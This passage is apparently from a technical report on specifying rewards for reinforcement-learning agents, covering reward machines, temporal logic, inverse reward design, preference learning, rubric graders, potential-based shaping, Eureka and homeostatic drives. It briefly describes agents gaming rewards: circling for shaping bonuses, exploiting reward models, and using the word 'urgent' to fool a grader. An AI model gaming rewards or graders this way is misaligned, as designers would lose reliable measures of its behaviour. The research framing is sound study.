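Memory can help with some of these goals. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose the designer values the average total minus a weight times the total's variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number gives a total of 1 every time, which is better if the weight is above 2. The agent can follow this policy only if it remembers the first number, and Bowling and colleagues note that adding that number to the state solves the problem.

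Competing goals are harder to express with a reward function. Suppose the two-store robot earns separate rewards for looking after its charge and its coolant, and three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). An owner who judges the robot by its worse result prefers the third. A weighted sum with positive weights $w_e$ and $w_w$ scores the policies $10w_e$, $10w_w$ and $4(w_e + w_w)$. The larger of the first two scores is at least $5(w_e + w_w)$, so the third policy never scores highest. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several returns only if a weighted sum can. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximising the worst return, giving one goal strict priority over another, or maximising one return once another has reached a threshold.

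Adding memory won't let a reward function express a threshold goal, because such a goal violates independence. Imagine a robot taxi that should carry as many passengers as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Plan A stays within the budget, while plan B carries more passengers but exceeds it, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi follows the chosen plan or a third, very frugal one. Both mixtures meet the budget on average, and the one containing B carries more passengers, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. Designers with such goals can use special algorithms that keep the returns separate, and Skalse and Abate list several.

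Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Telling a battery-powered robot to stay within reach of a charger is an instruction of the same kind. An ordinary reward can express such an instruction in any one environment, but the designer may have to list every state from which the agent can get back, and that list would be wrong in a different building.

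### Adding the store levels to the state

Memory solves the problem in the simple case of the two-store robot. Suppose its charger is at the left end of a corridor and its coolant station is at the right end, and the designer wants it to refill whichever store is lower. Halfway along, the robot should turn left if the charge is lower and right if the coolant is lower. Its position is the same in both cases, so a reward based only on position and action can't favor the correct turn in both.

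The correct turn depends on past visits. If $N_e(t)$ and $N_w(t)$ count the steps the robot has spent at each station, and neither store has hit empty or full, the levels are

$$e_t = e_0 - \delta_e t + \rho_e N_e(t), \qquad w_t = w_0 - \delta_w t + \rho_w N_w(t).$$

Under the drain and refill rules, each store's new level depends only on its old level and the robot's position, so the designer can compare the stores without keeping the whole history. The designer adds the two current levels, $e_t$ and $w_t$, to the position $x_t$, so the state becomes $(x_t, e_t, w_t)$. This is an example of state augmentation. The reward can now be 1 whenever the robot moves towards the station for the lower store or stays there, and 0 otherwise, which is a Markov reward on the larger state. As long as always choosing the lower store's station keeps the robot running, no policy can earn more than one that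 does this.

The policy needs access to the levels too. If only the reward function used them, the robot would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for the same move from the same place, with no way to tell the cases apart.

Augmentation makes the state larger, but much less than storing the history would. With 21 positions and ten bands for each of the two levels, there are 2,100 combinations. A robot that can move left, move right or stay has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of moves in 20 steps.

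A rule that a reward function can express may still be a bad rule. If both stores drain and refill at the same rates, this robot will usually leave a station after a single step of refilling, because the other store is then the lower one. If one step restores less than a round trip drains, both stores slowly run down. The designer might do better to reward the lower of the two levels at each step, $r_t = \min(e_t, w_t)$, which is also Markov on the larger state. This differs from maximising the worse of two separate returns. A robot that swung between full charge with almost no coolant and the reverse could have a reasonable average for each store, but it would receive almost no reward under the step-by-step minimum.

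### Reward machines

Many tasks require remembering only a few facts about the past, such as which errands the robot has finished. A reward machine stores these facts in a small automaton, which has a finite number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. The designer lists the states, chooses the relevant events, and specifies the next state and the reward for each combination of state and event.

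At each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and a labelling function checks which of the listed events have just occurred. The machine makes the matching transition and outputs the reward for it. The agent receives this reward along with the new states of the environment and the machine, and uses both states to choose its next action. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains that the two states together form a Markov state for the task, even when the environment's state alone does not. For example, an image of a grid may show which object the agent is standing on but not which ones it visited earlier, and the machine's state supplies that information.

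Suppose the two-store robot has to visit both stations, in either order, and then report to the kitchen for a reward of 1, after which the round starts again. The machine needs four states:

| Visited so far | At the charger | At the coolant station | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go to "charger only", reward 0 | Go to "coolant only", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Charger only | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "both", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
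| Coolant only | Go to "both", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Both | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "neither", reward 1 |

If the robot visits the kitchen, the coolant station, the charger and the kitchen again, the machine stays in "neither" at the first kitchen visit, moves to "coolant only" at the coolant station and "both" at the charger, and returns to "neither" at the second kitchen visit. The robot earns a reward of 1 for the second kitchen visit and 0 for each of the other visits.

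An even smaller machine solves the mopping and vacuuming task. It has a start state and one state for each tool, and it gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses a different tool from last time. The robot alternates between rooms, so it gets the most reward by mopping one and vacuuming the other. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that reward machines can express a ranking with this structure, while Markov rewards on the original state cannot.

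Reward machines suit tasks with distinct stages better than tasks that depend on continuously changing quantities. To express the rule about the lower store, the designer could build a machine with one state for "charge lower" and another for "coolant lower". But the labelling function would then have to measure or calculate the levels to detect when one fell below the other.

### From temporal logic to a machine

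Filling in a transition table becomes tedious as tasks grow. Designers can instead write the task as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In this language, $\mathsf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ eventually holds, $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ always holds, and $p \,\mathsf{U}\, q$ means that $q$ eventually holds and $p$ holds until then.

The instruction to visit both stations is $\mathsf{F}c \wedge \mathsf{F}w$, where $c$ stands for being at the charger, $w$ for being at the coolant station and $\wedge$ for "and". A program can turn this formula into a machine by rewriting it after each event to keep only what remains to be done. If the robot visits the charger first, $\mathsf{F}w$ remains. If it visits the coolant station first, $\mathsf{F}c$ remains. After both visits, the formula becomes true. The original formula and these three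 results correspond to the four rows of the table, so this procedure determines what the robot needs to remember.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) attaches a reward to each formula and rewrites the formulas step by step in this way. In one example, an agent earns 5.2 the first time one condition holds and 7.3 at every step from the first time another holds. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) converts rewards written in a richer logic into the smallest equivalent Markov decision process. The paper warns that an agent may receive no reward until it has completed the whole sequence, and suggests rewarding partial progress, but this reintroduces the risks of shaping.

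*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* also gives a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can express and linear temporal logic cannot, so temporal logic doesn't fully replace numerical rewards.

### Precise specifications in harder environments

An agent given a precise formula still has to work out how to satisfy it. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents follow temporal-logic instructions in 19 variants of simulated environments. Some agents move around a grid of letters, others drive or walk between coloured zones, and others control a robot arm. A typical formula requires a robot to reach the magenta zone while avoiding green and yellow, and then to reach blue while still avoiding green.

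Guo and colleagues compared five methods that train one policy to follow many different formulas. In the coloured-zone environment, they measured how often the agents satisfied formulas like those in training and formulas of unfamiliar kinds, many of which had longer sequences of goals:

| Method | What guides the policy | Familiar formulas | Unfamiliar formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The part of the formula still to be satisfied | 58% | 4% |
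| GCRL-LTL | A sequence of subgoals found by a search | 85% | 63% |
| RAD-embeddings | A learned summary of the automaton | 92% | 69% |
| DeepLTL | A learned summary of the subgoal sequence | 84% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only | 98% | 96% |

GenZ-LTL may do so well because an unfamiliar formula mostly gives it familiar subgoals in a new order. GenZ-LTL and the benchmark come from the same laboratory, so an independent comparison would be useful. Its success rate on the letter grid also fell when formulas became longer or listed more things to avoid.

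Agents broke safety rules more often in tasks without an end. When agents had to keep returning to some of the coloured zones and never enter others, those using GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 46 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent for DeepLTL and 4 per cent for GenZ-LTL.

Guo and colleagues then made the environments harder while using the same kinds of formula. Success rates fell when they replaced a simple point-like robot with a car and then with a four-legged robot. They also fell when camera images replaced distance measurements, when agents could see only nearby squares, when the zones moved, and when the formula applied to the whole robot arm instead of just its grippers. A more complex body made the formula harder to satisfy, though it didn't require a longer one.

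### Where the memory variables come from

At every step, the simulator in *SpecRLBench* gives the agent a readout of which conditions are true, such as the robot being in the green zone. Outside a simulator, someone has to choose these conditions and build a detector for each. Guo and colleagues list handling conditions that an agent never met in training as an unsolved problem.

An algorithm can do part of this work. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), the agent runs experiments to discover which automaton produces the rewards it observes. That method assumes a set of recognisable observations. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn the triggers directly from data, without predefined high-level symbols. They tested this in two simulated domains, Officeworld and Breakfastworld.

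These methods can discover what an agent must remember to predict its reward, but they need rewards to learn from. Someone must already be able to score the robot's histories, even if nobody has written down the rule. Otherwise, the memory variables have to come from the designer or from something that already keeps a record of the past, such as a battery's charge, which reflects how much the battery has been used.

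## Which methods reduce what the designer has to write?

Finding a good reward function by hand is slow even when one exists because, as Roy points out, testing each version means training an agent to convergence. To make the task easier, the designer can demonstrate the behaviour, judge the agent's attempts, add hints in a form that can't change the best policy, or have a language model write the reward code.

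### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Many tasks are easier to do than to describe. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrations nearly optimal. The agent then trains on that reward function. Besides the demonstrations, the designer usually supplies a list of features, which are measurable properties that the reward may depend on, such as the number of steps taken or grass squares crossed.

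A common version gives each trajectory $\xi$ the reward $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the totals of the features and $w$ lists their weights. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses trajectories with probability

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\xi)},$$

so good trajectories are more likely than bad ones, but mistakes happen. The algorithm picks the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable.

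Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut over two squares of grass or a detour that adds four steps, and its operator takes the detour in nine demonstrations out of ten. Under this model, odds of nine to one mean that the detour's reward is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If each step costs $c$ and each square of grass costs $g$, then

$$2g - 4c = 2.2.$$

A reward with $c = 0$ and $g = 1.1$ fits the demonstrations perfectly, and so does one with $c = 1$ and $g = 3.1$. But the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour if the robot is moved to a garden where the detour adds ten steps. The detour is still better by 2.2 under the first reward, while the shortcut is better by 3.8 under the second.

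Demonstrations in the second garden would separate $c$ from $g$, whereas more demonstrations in the first would only measure the 2.2 more precisely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two earlier studies that reduced ambiguity in this way, by combining behaviour from several tasks. The paper catalogues which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from each source of data, and examines whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the designer's purpose. In this example, either reward is fine if the robot will only work in the first garden.

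The approach also needs someone who can perform the task well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) object in *Eureka* that expert demonstrations are expensive and sometimes unavailable, and that the learned reward is often a black box. A designer who can't interpret the reward will have trouble telling whether it depends on the wrong thing.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward function written by hand is also evidence about what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. A designer who has only thought about dirt paths and grass will not include a penalty for lava, so an agent that takes the reward literally will treat lava as harmless.

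Inverse reward design replaces the literal reading with a question about probability: which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this one for those situations? Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w$ the weights that express what they wanted. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average feature totals of an agent that follows $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment. The model assumes that

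$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\,\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}},$$

so designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they were thinking of. A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\,\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\, P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ is the agent's prior belief and $Z(w)$ adds up the numerator's exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written instead.

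If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero for the designer's reward and for every alternative in $Z(w)$, because the agent can't encounter lava under any of them. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the fraction, and reading the reward doesn't change the agent's belief about that weight. The agent treats the missing penalty as unknown rather than zero.

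This uncertainty helps only if the agent accounts for it when planning. Suppose a shortcut over one square of lava avoids four steps, each with a reward of −0.1, and the agent's samples of the lava weight are spread evenly between −5 and 5. The average weight is zero, so an agent that maximises expected reward expects to gain 0.4 from the shortcut and takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the agent plan for the worst of its samples, under which the shortcut loses about 4.6.

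"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. A regression on 1,000 example squares converted the intended scores (1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass) into a reward based on the 50 numbers. A robot that optimised this reward directly entered lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to differ, a simple model of reward hacking. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

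A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions instead. The calculation is also demanding, because $Z(w)$ requires working out how an agent would behave under each alternative reward. The agent also has to know a lot about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as given, including the set of rewards the designer chose from and how an agent would respond to each.

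The weakest assumption may be that designers' errors are random. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty study made the same error of judging each situation in isolation. A reward written that way can produce bad behaviour even in the environment the designer had in mind, and the model would wrongly treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose modelling systematic errors as future work.

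### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often judge behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give rewards that agree with these choices, and the agent trains on those rewards. Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of answers and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

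Let $R(A)$ be the total reward that the model gives to clip $A$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[R(A) - R(B)]}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum \ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}),$$

summed over all the comparisons. If the network gives $A$ a total of 1 and $B$ a total of 0, it predicts that people will choose $A$ about 73 per cent of the time. A person who chooses $A$ adds 0.31 to the loss. One who chooses $B$ adds 1.31, and the next update raises $R(B)$ and lowers $R(A)$. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both totals changes nothing.

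The order of two clips is easier to learn than the size of the gap between them. If everyone prefers $A$, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the data put no upper limit on the gap. Suppose the owner of the two-store robot always prefers clips in which both stores are healthy to clips in which one is low. These answers show that both shortages are bad but not which is worse. To learn that, the algorithm needs comparisons between a coolant shortage and a charge shortage, and to answer them the owner has to make the same trade-off as a designer setting the weights $p_e$ and $p_w$. The owner makes it by looking at examples, which is probably easier than choosing numbers.

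The judge must also be able to see what matters. A video shows the robot standing at the coolant station but doesn't show how much coolant it has. An owner who judges from the video may prefer a robot that visits stations often over one that goes when it needs to. The designer can display the levels on the screen, but must know in advance that they are important.

A learned reward is still a proxy, so the earlier theorem about hackable rewards applies to it. The reward model is trained on clips of the agent's behaviour from earlier in training. As the agent improves, it finds behaviour that no judge has seen, and the model's reward predictions for that behaviour can be much too high. Developers can collect new comparisons during training, but people then have to keep judging for as long as the agent keeps changing.

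### Rubrics and model graders

A comparison shows the algorithm which answer is better, but not why. In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the human judges, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this works only when a correct answer can be verified. An open question about a patient's symptoms or a company's accounts may have many good answers and no single correct one to check against.

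Much research in 2025 and 2026 has turned to rubrics for such tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, and a grader, usually another language model, checks an answer against them. In the notation of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria, and $c_j(x, \hat{y})$ records whether the answer $\hat{y}$ meets criterion $j$. With weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, the reward is

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, \hat{y}).$$

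A reward from an answer key is the special case with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a check for an exact match.

Rubrics can be useful even when there is an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one project that combined checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions, and got better results than with either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that still reached the right answer. Checking only the final answer would have given those solutions full marks.

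Someone still has to write the criteria in a rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) draw on subject experts in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The survey describes QuRL, a system that collects criteria for each question from web pages, which saves the designer time but makes the reward depend on what those pages contain. A rubric also gives partial credit when an answer meets only some of the criteria, so an agent still learns something from an answer that falls slightly short.

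A rubric is easier to read than a neural network, but it has the same problems as any other weighted sum. Suppose a medical rubric gives 0.5 for the right diagnosis, 0.3 for warning the patient about dangerous symptoms and 0.2 for plain language. An answer with no warning can score 0.7, while one with a clear warning and a wrong diagnosis scores at most 0.5. A doctor would have to judge whether that ranking is right, and changing the three weights will move the problem to other pairs of answers. The two-store robot's reward of $e_t + w_t$ had the same fault.

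The model that grades the answers is a second source of error. If it counts any answer containing the word "urgent" as a warning, the agent will learn to use the word. A designer who uses a rubric therefore has to check both the criteria and whether the grader applies them correctly.

### Hints that can't change the best policy

Shaping speeds up learning but can create new behaviour, such as the DoorKey agent's walking in circles. In a much older case, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that they rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

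Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To help the agent, the designer adds 3 for each step to the right. A step right then gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so a step right and back gives 1 in total. With no discounting, the agent can collect more than 100 by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

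The designer can fix this by penalizing the agent for going back. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which roughly estimates how promising the state is, and adds the change in potential to the original reward at every step. In Klassen's example, the original reward is $-1$ per step and the potential rises by 3 with each state to the right. A step right therefore gives a reward of $2$ and a step left gives $-4$, so the round trip totals $-2$, as it did before shaping.

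Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. They add to the ordinary reward a shaping term

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. To see why the best policy stays the same, write out the shaped return of any trajectory that starts in $s_0$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
G' &= \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\, r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \,\big] \\
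&= G + \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\,\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots \\
&= G - \Phi(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the last leftover term shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on anything it does. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

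Ng and colleagues also proved that any transition-based shaping term without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another form safely, but has to check each case. A reward for reducing the drive has nearly the same form, with the potential equal to minus the drive.

The proof needs care when episodes end. If a trajectory stops in state $s_N$ after $N$ steps, there is no later step to cancel the last potential, and the sum becomes

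$$G' = G + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The extra term depends on where and when the agent stops, so it can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, each one step from the start. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of 0, the shaped returns are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

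The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends, including when a simulator cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps. Giving all final states the same non-zero potential isn't enough, because $\gamma^N$ still depends on how long the agent takes. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves non-zero potentials in final states, giving up the guarantee in return for faster learning.

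The designer can replace a weighted list of hints with one function, called a potential, that estimates progress. For a grid world where each intended move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. For a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags collected. Designers can also derive a potential from demonstrations or from an automaton such as a reward machine.

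The guarantee covers what the agent would eventually learn, not how quickly. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent an ideal potential, the exact optimal value of each square in a 25 × 25 grid. With this potential, the best moves earn a shaped reward of exactly 0 and all others earn less. The agent estimated the return from each action in each square. It soon learned to reach the goal when all the estimates started at 0, but it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1.

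This happens because the agent compares actions it has tried with those it hasn't. If every action's estimated value starts at 1, even the best move looks worse than the untried ones after one try, so the agent works through all the alternatives. If the estimates start at −1, almost any move looks better once tried, so the agent repeats whatever it did first. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had already shown that adding a fixed potential to these initial estimates leads to the same updates as shaping with it. A potential is in effect a first guess about the value of each state, and Müller and Kudenko's experiment shows that other first guesses can outweigh it.

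One proposed fix is to shift the potential by a constant, although this can create misleading rewards at final states. Discounting can also make a small step forward earn a penalty. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that moves from a state with a potential of 50 to one with 50.5 receives $0.99 \times 50.5 - 50 = -0.005$. The agent would still learn the right policy eventually, but the shaping reward would mislead it at first.

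*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews several attempts to extend the theorem. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the theorem still holds if the potential changes during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any Markov reward into a potential-based one, which would have let designers write whatever hints they liked. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can alter the best policy. Their own method reduces the hints to nothing by the end of training.

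Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behavior is optimal under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is bad. If a driving reward makes crashing better than staying parked, the shaping will help the car learn that preference faster.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model that can write programs can also write reward functions. Ma and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind, Eureka, in 2023. The designer supplies a sentence describing the task, the source code that defines the environment's variables, and a fitness function $F$ that scores a trained policy. For many tasks, $F$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

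Eureka then runs a search:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one in a fast simulator and scores the results with $F$.
3. It takes the best reward function and summarises in text how each of its terms changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 modified versions.

After five rounds, the system keeps the best reward it has found. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, generating 400 candidate rewards per task.

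Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks, including walking and two-handed manipulation, with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards did better than those written by the tasks' designers in 83 per cent of cases, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. When the system received only the $F$ scores, without the text summaries, its average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, it did worse but still matched or beat the human rewards on most of those nine, so the search seems to account for a good part of the result.

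The comparison with human experts is a little uneven. Eureka chose each of its rewards by testing many candidates against $F$, the same function that decided the final score, and the published human rewards may not have had that advantage. The human rewards had a different advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. Ma and colleagues also found that Eureka improved on human rewards when it started from them, even poor ones. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw.

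Eureka's output is code that a designer can read, and an example from the paper shows why reading it is worthwhile. The reward for turning an object in a robot hand combines a rotation term (weight 0.5), a distance term (0.3) and a penalty for spinning the object too fast (0.2). The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and equals $e^{-5(v - 0.5)}$ above that, where $v$ is the speed. It jumps to nearly 1 just above the limit but falls below 0.01 at a speed of 1.5, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. Probably nobody would have written this on purpose, but a search that keeps whatever scores well on $F$ won't remove it as long as the reward scores well.

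The designer's intentions now have to be in $F$, which can leave out things that people notice at once. Ma and colleagues had a simulated humanoid learn to run, once with the fitness function guiding the search and once with a person describing in words what looked wrong. They showed videos of both to 20 people, and a large majority preferred the second runner. It was a bit slower, but Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

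GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models write much better code. But repeating the experiment on the same tasks wouldn't prove much, because Ma and colleagues released Eureka's reward functions and newer models may have been trained on them. The DoorKey failure, from a 2026 test of rewards written by a language model, shows that the older problems with hints persist.

One response is to limit what the model can write. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that understands both images and text to guide the potential function for tasks with a sparse reward. As long as final states have a potential of zero, errors in the model's estimate of how close a state is to the goal can't change which policy is best. The system can also keep improving the potential during training. But Müller and Kudenko's failures with a perfect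 estimate suggest that a bad one can still waste a lot of training time. The designer also still has to write the sparse reward, which defines the task.

The table sets out how each method changes the designer's work.

| Method | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Choosing the weights | Expert demonstrations, a list of features, and enough different situations to separate rewards that fit equally well |
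| Inverse reward design | Anticipating every situation the agent might meet | A record of the situations the designer had in mind, a model of the designer's errors, and a rule for acting under uncertainty |
| Comparisons by people | Writing any formula | Many judgements, a display of everything relevant, and new judgements as the agent changes |
| Rubrics and model graders | Writing a program that recognises a good answer | Criteria, weights, and checks on the grader |
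| Potential-based shaping | Checking whether hints change the best policy | An estimate of progress, zero potential wherever an episode ends, and suitable starting values for the learner |
| Rewards written by a language model | Writing and revising the reward code | A fitness function, access to the environment's variables, hundreds of training runs, and a review of the resulting code |

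## How is a reward computed from the agent's bodily state?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning computes the reward from the agent's internal state, whereas all of the methods above get it from someone's judgement of the task or of the agent's behaviour.

### From Hull's drives to a formula

The idea of basing reward on bodily state is older than reinforcement learning. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn largely because some actions reduce a drive, the urge that a bodily need produces. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) gives energy as an example. The body's sugar level changes over time, and a deficit produces hunger, which eating relieves.

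A few years later the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four linked electrical units, each with a pivoting magnet that had to stay near the middle of its range. Whenever a magnet swung too far, a switch kept changing that unit's connections at random until the machine settled. Ashby had specified acceptable values for a few internal variables without specifying the behaviour that would maintain them. But the homeostat kept no record of what had worked before.

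Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it could not easily explain several facts. Animals eat, drink and shiver before they have any deficit. People work for money, although money satisfies no bodily need by itself. Food injected into a vein reduces the need for food but isn't rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out to explain these facts in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*.

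Keramati and Gutkin use drive reduction as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because the agent maximises the return, an action can become valuable by leading to drive reductions much later. This accounts for anticipatory behaviour and for the value of money. To explain the results with injected food, Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate a meal's effect from its taste, and that this estimate can be wrong.

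Others had combined drives with reinforcement learning before Keramati and Gutkin. In 1994 Hugues Bersini punished an agent whenever its internal variables left a permitted range, and in 2006 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto computed a reward from several drives, giving priority to drives whose resources were hard to reach. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) added an explicit formula for the drive and a proof that maximising the reward keeps the body near its set points.

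### The drive function

Let $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$ be the levels of the $N$ regulated variables at step $t$, and let $h_i^*$ be the set point of variable $i$. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad n > m > 1.$$

The reward for a step is the drop in drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

The letters $m$ and $n$ change places between papers. The 2014 paper uses them as above. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) puts $m$ inside the sum, so its condition is $m > n > 1$. The 2011 paper puts $n$ inside the sum but gives the condition as $m > n > 2$. With a single need, that combination would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

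In this example, each of the two-store robot's stores has a capacity of 10 units and a set point of 5, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. If only one store is off its set point, by $x$ units, the drive is $(x^4)^{1/2} = x^2$. The table shows the robot's reward for one unit of charge in four situations.

| Situation | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 4 below, coolant at its set point | 16 | 9 | 7 |
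| Charge 2 below, coolant at its set point | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both at their set points | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both 4 below | 22.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |

A unit of charge earns the robot more reward the further its charge is below the set point. As the robot charges from 4 units below the set point, successive units earn 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a further unit earns −1. Unlike a robot that earns a fixed reward at every station, this one gains nothing more from charging once it reaches the set point, while the penalty for its falling coolant grows with every step. The formula is symmetric, so it treats a completely full battery as just as bad as an empty one, and a designer who wants to penalize only shortages would have to change it.

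In the last row of the table, being short of coolant lowers the reward for charge from 7 to 4.3, even though the robot's total need is greater. This makes the robot more selective about which store to fill. If charge is 4 below and coolant 2 below, a unit of charge earns about 6.6 and a unit of coolant about 0.5. If the drive were simply the sum of the two squares, they would earn 7 and 3. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to deal with its most urgent need first, without the designer writing a rule about priorities.

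These effects depend on the two exponents. With $m = 1$, the drive is a plain sum, so a shortage of one resource does not affect the reward for another. With $n = m$ and a single need, each unit gained below the set point brings the same reward, however hungry the agent is. One unit should represent a comparable amount of need in each store, because the formula has no separate weights.

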